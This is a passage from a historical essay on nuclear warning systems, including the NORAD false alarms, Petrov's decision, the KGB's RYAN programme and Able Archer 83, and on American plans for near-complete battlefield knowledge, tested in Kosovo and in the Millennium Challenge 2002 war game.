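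Bomber crews started their engines, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. This time NORAD launched no fighters. Once again the radars and satellites showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and it recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day.

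The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from June 1980, not November 1979. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would make this the November 1979 alarm. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places the call on 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, because the alarm that day came in the early morning and the chip was producing twos, which would fit the figure of 2,200.

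Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but argued that the people who read the data would make sure there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Current commitments to human control of nuclear launch still reflect this argument. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought it too comforting. If an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, the same officers might have been jumpier. He also thought that blaming a chip or a tape let officials avoid asking what was wrong with the system's design.

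In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report to Congress, GAO, the government's auditor, blamed the system's problems on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers. The upgrade had begun in 1968 and was still unfinished. In testimony, GAO (1985) also cited lax test procedures.

### How far could anyone trust a warning?

The system was good at detecting real missiles. On the evening of 14 March 1980 it detected two Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, and the area that one missile might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference call to assess the threat. Five minutes later they knew that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the call. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he had joined within a minute and that the procedures had worked well in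 the White House. The sensors reduced uncertainty, because without them an American president in a crisis would have had to guess whether missiles were in the air.

Yet the system also gave at least five false warnings of attack between October 1979 and June 1980. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the first, on 3 October, when one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At that rate, about one false warning every 50 days, there would be 2,000 in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. If the chance of a Soviet surprise attack on any given day was one in 100,000, there would be one real warning in the same period. An officer who saw an attack on the screen and knew nothing else should therefore have thought the warning about 2,000 times more likely to be false than real.

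The reason is the low base rate, meaning that an attack is extremely unlikely on any given day. In a severe crisis the base rate rises. If the chance of attack were one in 100 per day, 100 days would bring one real warning and two false ones, so the same warning would have a one-in-three chance of being real. Sagan's worry about crises is therefore about more than nerves, because a false alarm is more dangerous when warnings deserve to be taken more seriously.

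The Air Force could learn from its mistakes more easily when bombing trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Trucks were common, and it could check its counts and try again the next night. Warning crews could practise on Soviet test launches, but they had no real attack to learn from. Their mistakes were also harder to undo. The Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines on a doubtful warning because bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall a missile. In Laos the computer's output went to an officer choosing a stretch of road, while NORAD's would have gone to a president with a few minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

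### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The Soviet Union had its own launch-detection satellites, a year-old system called Oko. On 26 September 1983 it signalled a "mass launch" of missiles from the United States. The system gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars never confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

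Accounts of what he did next conflict. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with breaking protocol by not informing his superiors. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) says he dismissed the alarm at once and the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his conclusion. Miles, a historian who has worked in the archives of the former Soviet bloc, takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack, since frightened people would have challenged that conclusion. The inference is fair for the officers on duty but weaker for the political leaders, who did not have to react to the alarm.

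Petrov's reasoning was sound for the alarm he faced, but it would have failed at NORAD in 1979, where the screens showed the kind of attack officers expected at the start of a real war.

If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had little time to choose a response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence, estimated in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report declassified in 2015, that they would usually have had no more than ten minutes. Probably no more than three politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and one of them was the General Secretary, Yuri Andropov, whose kidneys failed at about the time of the alarm.

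Soviet planners also expected NATO's new Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany that winter, to cut their warning time to about eight minutes. They thought the missile could fly 2,500 kilometres, far enough to reach the Moscow area, but its real range of 1,800 kilometres was too short. One Soviet response in the 1980s was Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if a strike killed the leadership. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

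### RYAN: scoring the danger of war

A satellite can detect an attack only after it has begun. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, wanted earlier warning, which it sought through a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a computer model at the centre of the programme. The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, that without it the KGB could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers.

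The model held some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, drawn from factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It set the overall power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of that:

| Soviet score | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
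| 45 | The score calculated in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; Soviet security no longer guaranteed |

One informant claimed that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of its score falling below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such a plan, or that the model was tied to military operations. But the Board thought such a score would have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

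The score could at best measure relative strength. KGB analysts linked it to war by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Under that assumption, a bad year for the Soviet economy would make war appear closer even if nobody in Washington had changed their mind. The KGB had put its guess about the enemy's choices into the model and then treated that guess as a result.

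The other half of RYAN was a checklist of signs that an attack was coming. From 1981 the KGB made watching for such signs a top priority for its officers abroad, and in February 1983 it told its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums removing their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. On Wall Street they were to watch the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

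Many of these things would happen before a nuclear war, but they also happen in peacetime. A blood drive is evidence of war only if blood drives are more likely when war is coming, and the checklist did not account for how often they took place anyway. The American hamlet scores in Vietnam, though flawed, did include that kind of comparison. The problem grew with the length of the list, which had 292 indicators in its final form. If each had a 5 percent chance of turning up in any fortnight for innocent reasons, about 15 would turn up each fortnight on average.

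The Board describes how this could become a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which fear in Moscow led to requests for signs of war, and the answers increased the fear. The RYAN officers in the London embassy did not believe that an attack was near, but they reported what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 they cabled a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a matter "of strategic importance". Moscow singled out their report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. Reports usually arrived without their sources, so an analyst in Moscow could not easily tell when a secret cable came from a newspaper.

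Miles thinks this account greatly exaggerates RYAN's influence. In his reading of East German and Czechoslovak files, RYAN was still a research project at a KGB institute in 1983. The services were still arguing about which indicators to include and didn't settle the list until 1986. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

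The two accounts seem to be partly about different things. The collection drive was under way in 1983, whether or not a computer could yet turn its results into a warning. But the Board's best examples of the cycle date from spring 1984, after RYAN is supposed to have brought the world close to war.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983. Staffs at command posts practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war. The 1983 version used new procedures and simulated the full increase in alert levels, from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads.

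The Soviet reaction was unusual. The Board found that air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, that most flights stopped for a week, presumably to keep aircraft available for combat, and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet military planners had long assumed that an attack might begin under cover of an exercise. The Board concluded from this that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger", but it called the depth of that concern "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to get the report released, however, declared that the war scare had been real.

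Miles sees much less danger. East German planners knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general later recalled that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release channels and expected to recognise a real order. If so, good intelligence helped keep the exercise from looking like an attack. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic business. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, while the Board says it had ended by the 11th. He traces most of the alarming accounts to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

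Some of the evidence against a scare is weak too, because much of it is what Soviet officials remembered years later. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff, told an interviewer in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent", but the Board cites a report that he had said in 1984 that it was. Neither side has the Soviet records that might settle the matter, since the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The evidence supports the claim that some Soviet commanders took substantial precautions against an attack that nobody in the West was planning, but not the claim that the Soviet Union nearly launched its missiles in November 1983.

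American intelligence had been far more certain. In May 1984 it stated in an official estimate, "We believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, while conceding that it had too little information on how those leaders thought. The Board objected to this way of working even more than to the conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out the few plausible explanations, give each a rough probability, and say what would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The most dangerous mistake would be to wrongly reject the possibility that Soviet leaders were afraid, so it justified precautions even at low odds, just as the commander in the earlier example defended the bridge that was less likely to be attacked.

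During the exercise, nobody made that calculation. When Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert level, he recommended that American forces not raise theirs. Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid. The Board called it "a fortuitous, if ill-informed decision".

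## What did the American plan of the 1990s to see the whole battlefield promise?

In the mid-1990s, American military leaders promised that linked sensors, computers and guided weapons would show commanders nearly everything of military importance in an area slightly larger than Greece, and let American forces strike what they saw before the enemy had time to react. In his more careful writing, Admiral William Owens, the plan's main advocate, promised only that American commanders would face much less uncertainty than their opponents. Owens sometimes went further, as did other officials, and by 2002 the Air Force and the Navy were promising to predict what an enemy would do.

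### Earlier versions of the idea

William Westmoreland had been sceptical of the sensor barrier in Vietnam, but by 1969 he was predicting a more ambitious system, an automated battlefield. In a speech printed the following year, he said it would keep commanders "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama". Reynolds (2022), in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, treats this as an early statement of a hope that American planners have kept returning to.

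The Pentagon was already working on the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which was meant to help leaders make accurate and timely decisions. Thom Hawkins and Alexander Kott, who both worked on such technology for the US Army, describe it as a sprawling collection of computer programs in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Several agencies worked on it from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 until the mid-1990s. Hawkins and Kott include it in more than thirty years of attempts to build intelligent aids for commanders, which they say had relatively little success.

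Some Soviet officers took American technology more seriously than many Americans did. McMaster traces the idea of a "military-technical revolution" to Russian thinkers of the 1960s, who expected the United States to combine precision weapons with computers and sensors. The Soviets called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors find a target, a computer assigns a weapon and the weapon hits before the target has moved. Owens's plan also combined sensors, computers and precision weapons.

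In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme costing about a billion dollars, partly out of fear that Japan would build more intelligent computers first. One of its projects was a battle management system for the Navy. It relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. One rule might be to send a helicopter whenever a ship detects a submarine within 30 kilometres, and with enough such rules a computer could propose a plan. An expert system has no rule for a situation its authors did not foresee, yet DARPA's founding document promised help in "unpredictable" situations. Reynolds reports that the results were mixed and that the programme generally failed to deliver the AI it had promised, because of technical obstacles and a shortage of money.

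### Why the Gulf War looked like proof

In early 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for about five weeks and then drove them out of Kuwait in a hundred-hour ground campaign. Television viewers saw bombs hitting their targets and Iraqi conscripts surrendering, but little of the ground fighting. Colonel John Warden, who had led the planning of the air campaign, said a new kind of war "had its birth in Mesopotamia". He thought Iraq's position had been hopeless after the first week of bombing.

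In *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Johnson and Libicki, 1996), a volume from the Pentagon's National Defense University, Martin Libicki estimates that American forces found and destroyed almost all the important conventional infrastructure targets and about half of Iraq's tanks and artillery before the ground attack. They did much worse against nuclear facilities and the mobile launchers for Iraq's Scud missiles. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, showed reporters a video of what he took to be a strike on Scuds, but the vehicles were fuel trucks. According to McMaster, it seems certain that the bombing destroyed none of the mobile launchers.

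These failures could be treated as problems for better sensors to solve, and Libicki expected better tactical intelligence to find far more Scuds. But McMaster thought the war was a poor guide to the next one. He cites the official survey of the air war, which found that open desert, control of the air and a conventional enemy had made conditions ideal, and warned against expecting them again. He also cites the analyst Stephen Biddle, who attributed the one-sided victory to the combination of American technology, Iraqi mistakes and a large difference in skill.

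The plan also suited a smaller defence budget, because commanders who knew where everything was might win with fewer troops. Stuart Johnson, Libicki's co-editor, pointed out that defence spending was 35 percent lower than a decade earlier and that sending another force the size of the one in the Gulf would take 80 percent of the active Army and Air Force.

### Owens's system of systems

Owens was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US military. Owens (1996) complained in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* that the Pentagon planned and paid for its radars, radios and missiles one at a time and so overlooked what they could do together. He called the combination a system of systems, and most of its parts already had funding.

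Suppose an enemy tank column is heading for the northern bridge in the earlier example. The first part of Owens's system is sensing. Satellites, radar aircraft and drones find the column, while other equipment reports where the brigade's own vehicles are. The second is command and computing. Staff and computers identify the vehicles as tanks, work out where they are going, choose a unit to attack them and send it the order. The third is precision force, such as a guided missile that hits the leading tank. Owens also counted infantry and information warfare as precision force if they acted quickly and accurately.

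He expected the biggest gains where two parts overlapped. Sensing and computing together would produce dominant battlespace knowledge. Computing and precision force would allow "near perfect" matching of units to missions. Precision force and sensing would show what each strike had done, which the Air Force had been unable to establish in Laos. Knowing the results would improve the picture for the next strike, so American forces could act again before the enemy had dealt with the first attack.

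Owens defined dominant battlespace knowledge broadly, as everything from "automated target recognition to knowledge of an opponent's operational scheme". The result would be a growing gap between American forces and any opponent in their understanding of everything of military significance. Dominance was therefore relative, so the United States could have it while still missing a good deal. The definition also grouped two very different things, since a sensor can identify a tank but cannot reveal a plan that the enemy may still change.

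Paul Bracken, another contributor to the volume, calculated what such knowledge might achieve. In October 1994 Iraq had moved about 1,700 armoured vehicles towards Kuwait. If 200 aircraft each flew twice a day with four anti-tank weapons, they could fire 1,600 weapons. If half the weapons destroyed a vehicle, Iraq would lose 800 in a day, nearly half the force. Bracken thought no army could hold together under such losses. The calculation assumes that the pilots know where the vehicles are and do not attack the same one twice. If they found targets for only a quarter of their weapons, they would destroy 200 vehicles at the same hit rate.

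For this result, Bracken assumed only equipment that the Pentagon was already planning to buy, with no breakthrough in sensors or computing. He expected a harder and slower American win in Korea, where he counted about 15,000 important targets. Destroying them at 800 a day would take almost three weeks.

### What would stay hidden

Libicki thought that by about 2008 American forces could follow large vehicles, ships and aircraft as they moved within an area of 200 by 200 nautical miles, and could locate artillery and even most gunfire. They would still struggle to tell a hostile infantryman from a civilian, or to know whether the people in a pickup truck were armed and meant harm. For that they would need human informants, and the number of informants does not grow the way computing power does.

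Even the things that sensors could see would produce too much data. A single image of the whole battlefield, detailed enough to show objects ten centimetres across, would take up roughly a hundred trillion bytes and be out of date as soon as something moved. The sensors would therefore have to scan everything coarsely and examine only what seemed interesting. Libicki pointed out that this leaves users open to surprise, because the system may ignore whatever its designers did not expect. His example was the German attack through the Ardennes, a direction the defenders had largely ruled out.

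He also described how an enemy might adapt. Troops could cross a border disguised as commercial traffic, hide in cities and forests, and keep weapons in vehicles that looked civilian until the moment of attack. He still supported the plan, because an army that has to hide among lorries is much worse at conquering and occupying a country than one with tanks. Forcing an aggressor to fight that way would be a real achievement. This may be the best argument for the plan, because it still holds if the enemy adapts. However, it is about stopping invasions, and it applies much less to an army that has to hold a city against people who only want it to leave.

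Libicki also argued that sensors could save American lives. Many of the Army's casualties in Vietnam came from search-and-destroy missions, in which soldiers searched for the enemy and aircraft or artillery often destroyed it. If sensors could do the searching, fewer soldiers would have to walk into ambushes.

### Network-centric warfare

Owens mostly described equipment. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998), in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine, were more interested in how a connected force would behave. Arthur Cebrowski was a vice admiral and later ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, which insists that the idea is "not narrowly about technology", gives most of the causal chain:

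1. A network gives every unit access to information that others have collected.
2. The force as a whole then has better information than the enemy, which is called information superiority.
3. Units at every level share the same understanding of the situation.
4. Commanders turn this advantage into action quickly ("speed of command").
5. Scattered units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders ("self-synchronisation").

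Cebrowski and Garstka added a last step, "lock-out", in which the force acts so fast that it closes off the enemy's options. If the company at the southern bridge sees on its screen that the whole attack is going north, it might send its tanks north at once. The attackers would then meet a defence they had not planned for, and by the time they had a new plan, the situation would have changed again.

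The idea borrowed heavily from business. In a book published the same year, Garstka and two co-authors applied Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. Ten units can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. But a connection is useful only if one unit knows something that the other needs, and it transmits mistakes as easily as facts. Bracken had warned that faulty data would spread from unit to unit, and that extra connections would make this worse unless people checked the reports against each other. The false attack warning of 1979 had reached three American command posts in this way.

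Cebrowski and Garstka also expected war to work like business, where companies can use an early lead to shut out competitors. In older warfare, they wrote, "reversals are possible, and frequently the outcome is in doubt". T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied in the same magazine with *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He took them to be promising dominance so total that enemies would have to submit, and noted that they supported this with business studies.

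Three years later some of the idea's supporters, Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001), admitted in *Understanding Information Age Warfare* that they had a "highly immature notion" of how the links in the chain fitted together, and that many people considered its value unproven. They proposed measuring each link separately. By 2005 Cebrowski was more confident, writing in the foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* that progress in Afghanistan and Iraq was "most encouraging".

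### Owens's answers to his critics

Owens addressed the main objections, including that opponents adapt, as the North Vietnamese had. He agreed that enemies would try to counter the system and that every military advantage eventually erodes, but thought an advantage was still worth having while it lasted. He also argued that better information would help American forces learn and adapt faster than their opponents. This is a good answer as long as the Americans can tell what the enemy has changed, but in Laos the sensors could not detect that drivers had moved to unwatched roads.

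Another objection was that relying on information technology would give enemies a weak point to attack. Owens replied that the military would keep looking for flaws so that it found them first, that newer equipment such as fibre-optic cable was harder to tap, and that the system had enough spare parts and routes to degrade slowly instead of collapsing. Spare routes are useful if a cable is cut or a radar destroyed, but not much help against false information in a working system.

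He said of critics who objected that war is always foggy, "Of course they are correct." He accepted that commanders would never understand a battlefield perfectly and that weapons would never work every time. The system did not offer "omniscience or omnipotence", and he thought what mattered was having less fog and friction than the other side. He thought analysts could test much of this, but that they had a lot more to do before anyone could say whether it was right.

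### How the promise grew

On other occasions Owens was much less careful. In 1995, after acknowledging that some people believed there would always be a fog of war, he added, "I know quite a lot about these programs." In his later book *Lifting the Fog of War* he wrote that commanders would see everything of military significance in the combat zone. McMaster collected these statements and the official ones that accompanied and followed them:

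| Year | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Owens | It would soon be possible to "see and understand everything on the battlefield" |
| 1996 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Vision 2010* | Fog would remain, but the battlefield would be "considerably more transparent" |
| 1996 | Ronald Fogleman, Air Force chief of staff | American forces would be able to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth" |
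| 2000 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Vision 2020* | Better information than the enemy's would not be perfect information or end the fog of war |
| 2002 | Air Force | It would "anticipate our adversary's next move before he makes it" |
| 2002 | Navy | Commanders would foresee possible enemy actions "days or weeks in advance" |

The promises grew unevenly. The Joint Chiefs added warnings in 2000, after the air war over Kosovo, but a draft revision in July 2002 left out the words "fog" and "friction". Fogleman's promise was about finding things, which better sensors can do, but the Air Force and the Navy were now promising to predict decisions that an enemy might not yet have made.

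### McMaster's objection

McMaster credited the technology with greatly improving how American units moved and worked together in the invasion of Iraq. Soldiers could see their own side's positions and many of the enemy's on digital maps, receive new orders quickly and keep moving through blinding sandstorms. He wrote that technology can greatly reduce friction, and that the armed forces should pursue network-centric warfare "as a vital capability, not a strategy".

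He objected to designing an army on the assumption that it would nearly always know what it faced. He listed questions that had mattered most before the invasion, such as whether Iraqi officers would obey an order to use chemical weapons, whether they would blow up the bridges over the Euphrates, and whether the people of Baghdad would welcome the Americans. The answers depended on what people would decide under pressure, which no sensor could have detected.

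He thought planning for certainty would create weakness because it encouraged planners to replace armour and firepower with information. The Army was designing a new, lighter force around a formula that added manoeuvre, firepower and protection, multiplied the sum by leadership, and raised the result to the power of information. If the lighter force scores 9 before information is counted, then with information at 2 it scores 81, the same as a much heavier force that scores 81 with information at 1. But if the network fails and information drops to 1, the lighter force scores only 9, and it may already be in contact with the enemy.

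Knowing this, commanders of such a force would wait for a clear picture before moving. Long-range weapons would belong to higher headquarters, so units in trouble would depend on radio links to get help. Junior officers would get used to waiting for information and be more likely to freeze when it did not come. McMaster concluded that a force designed to be fast would move slowly, and that an enemy who hid well or jammed the network would gain time.

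He also thought it mattered where the idea came from. The Air Force and the Navy were the most enthusiastic about near-certainty, and their aircraft and ships operate in fairly open surroundings. On land an enemy can hide among buildings, forests and civilians. The Marine Corps, which fights in all three environments, rejected the idea and continued to describe war in terms of chaos, friction and uncertainty. Owens replied that cities and jungles are harder to see into but that this was no reason not to try. That is true, but it doesn't help an army decide how much armour it can give up.

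McMaster wanted balanced forces that had more spare capacity and left more decisions to small units, even if this made them somewhat less efficient. Such forces were expensive. David Alberts, who wrote the chapter on command in Johnson and Libicki's volume, had also warned against sacrificing firepower to rely on information, but he doubted that falling budgets would allow a large reserve force as insurance. Supporters of the plan could fairly say that the force would be smaller with or without better information, which justifies buying the sensors but not assuming that they will work.

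Military planners kept this ambition despite the criticism. The Army's slogan for its lighter force was "see first, understand first, act first". In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for linking its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, built on the words "sense", "make sense" and "act". Reynolds argues from such parallels that planners keep presenting an old hope as a response to new threats. His evidence is mostly about language, so it does not show that the newer systems will fail. He also acknowledges that AI is far more capable than in the days of Strategic Computing.

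## How did the plan for near-complete knowledge fare from 1999 to 2009?

Between 1999 and 2009 the United States tried the plan in two wars and a very large war game, and the Army began designing a force that could not work without it. The technology was very good at showing commanders where their own units were and at bombing targets quickly once someone had found them. It was much worse at finding enemies who hid and at predicting what they would do.

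### Hunting tanks in Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 over the conflict in Kosovo, a Serbian province where most people were ethnic Albanians. NATO leaders had authorised three nights of strikes to bring Serbia back to peace talks. Serbia responded by driving hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes, and the bombing went on for 78 days. No NATO ground troops were fighting, so pilots had to find Serbian tanks themselves, usually from above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

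Haun (2019), one of those pilots, flew the A-10, an aircraft built to attack ground forces. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, he writes that the Serbs moved at night or under cloud, hid their tanks, and put out more decoys as the war went on. Troops also drove between villages in stolen civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. Few American tactics worked for more than several days.

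On 8 April the crew of a radar aircraft told Haun that 50 vehicles were moving west of Pristina, the provincial capital. He flew over and saw refugees. The radar had detected the movement but could not show who was moving. The crew then told him that a Predator, a slow drone with a magnifying video camera, had spotted two armoured carriers and a tank. Haun found them and hit one, which he identified as a self-propelled gun. When he visited the village in 2010, two brothers who had fought for the Kosovo Liberation Army confirmed the strike.

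It was the only live Predator sighting Haun received in the war. A month later he inferred from mud tracks and empty earthworks that Serbian armour was inside a barn, but this time people on the ground did not confirm it. Haun visited only six of the 73 places he had attacked, most of them near main roads, and admits that his evidence is anecdotal. It suggests that pilots were reliable about what they saw and less reliable about what they deduced.

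### How many tanks did NATO hit?

When the bombing stopped in June 1999, American commanders announced large Serbian losses, which Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, quotes. In September General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, published lower figures. A British government answer in Hansard (2000) compares these with the wrecks that investigators had found:

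| | Claimed, June 1999 | NATO's revised count of hits | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | about 120 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 |

According to The Independent, a team of 35 experts visited 429 places and examined 181 reported hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. They found wrecks for 26 and accepted another 67 on other evidence. Nineteen were duplicates, nine were decoys, and the experts could not confirm the remaining 60. Only 14 of the 26 wrecks in the first row were tanks, close to the 13 the Serbian commander said he had lost.

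Decoys therefore explain one report in twenty, a smaller share than their fame suggests. The true share may be higher, because investigators could recognise a decoy only if enough of it was left, and some of the 60 doubtful cases may have been decoys.

The revised count was also disputed. Newsweek obtained an internal report listing 58 accurate strikes on military vehicles and guns, against 744 that NATO had "confirmed", and accused the Air Force of suppressing it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replied that the document was a working draft of one part of the study. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that wrecks were scarce because any army clears its damaged equipment from the battlefield. Haun's witnesses partly supported him, saying the Serbs had towed some vehicles away. A Newsweek reporter pointed out in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that only 40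 of the 956 weapons NATO had used against these tanks were guided, and quoted the investigators' view that pilots had probably misidentified some of the vehicles they hit. The evidence fits any number between 26 and 93. Owens had expected sensors to show what each strike had done, but in Kosovo they did not.

Haun thinks the tank count was the wrong measure. A low count can mean that the air campaign failed, or that it frightened the enemy into hiding its tanks. Driving tanks into hiding is normally a success, because an army that disperses to avoid bombs cannot concentrate against an opposing army. But in Kosovo the Serbs had no opposing army to fear, so they left their tanks under cover and used rifles and cars to continue expelling people. Haun concludes that the attacks on Serbian forces failed because they did not stop the expulsions.

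Better sensors did solve part of the problem. Flying over Afghanistan in 2004 with a new targeting camera, Haun could often tell from medium altitude whether a person on a trail was a man or a woman by the way they walked.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, held the largest experiment of its kind. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, it cost $250 million and had 13,500 participants, some of them troops at nine training sites and the rest working with computer simulations. The exercise, which Congress had ordered, was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces could use better knowledge to win in weeks a war that would otherwise take months.

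Much depended on operational net assessment, a tool that merged data from separate intelligence agencies into a picture of the enemy as one connected system. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon briefing transcript, Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, explained the principle that if you push on A, then B and C will happen.

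The scenario was set in 2007. The American side, called Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The other side, Red, had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who played a rogue commander controlling half of a country in the Persian Gulf. Van Riper already distrusted such exercises. In an exercise the year before, the referees had told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though the American commander never knew where they were. The referees assumed that future sensors would have found them.

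*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) is Van Riper's account of how his side, Red, fought. It stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept phone calls and radio messages, so he rarely used them for anything important. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. He also relied on officers who had known each other for years and needed few instructions. His motto was "in command and out of control". In van Creveld's terms, Red had organised itself to need less information.

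Blue had several warnings. An intelligence summary of 15 July noted that Red's aircraft seemed to be practising a nearly simultaneous air and surface strike on an important American ship. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft Red intended to use rehearsed over land, and Blue did not react. Blue had sent Red an ultimatum that expired on the morning of 27 July. President George W. Bush's government had recently announced that it would attack threats before they materialised, so Van Riper assumed an invasion was coming and struck first.

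Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives attacked. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the system that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, and according to Zenko sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper thought it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

Cash told reporters that the net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all" and that "obviously, it failed." He could watch both sides, and before the surprise strike he saw that Bell's staff had no idea it was coming. Bell himself had sensed something. Cash thought this was because Bell used the exercise's new communications network, designed to share data, to talk constantly with other commanders, and they had learned from experience not to trust the staff's recommendations.

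More data would not necessarily have helped the staff. Van Riper reported that the assessment's database already described Red's couriers and unusual style of command. Yet the people who modelled the effects of Blue's attacks assumed that once bombs destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They expected Red to behave as Americans would, until detailed briefings changed their minds.

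### Was it wrong to refloat the fleet?

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, ordered the referees to refloat the ships because real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to rehearse an invasion that required a fleet, and he had transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Van Riper's report says that the referees finally counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

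Kernan also thought the simulation had exaggerated the losses. Real ships were taking part off the American coast, where they had to keep to narrow training lanes, and the computer copied their positions into the simulated Gulf. The fleet therefore appeared close to the enemy's shore, though the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The ships' simulated automatic defences also attacked airliners and merchant vessels, so the controllers had turned some of the defences off. These flaws are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships, but they do not explain why Blue's staff missed the preparations.

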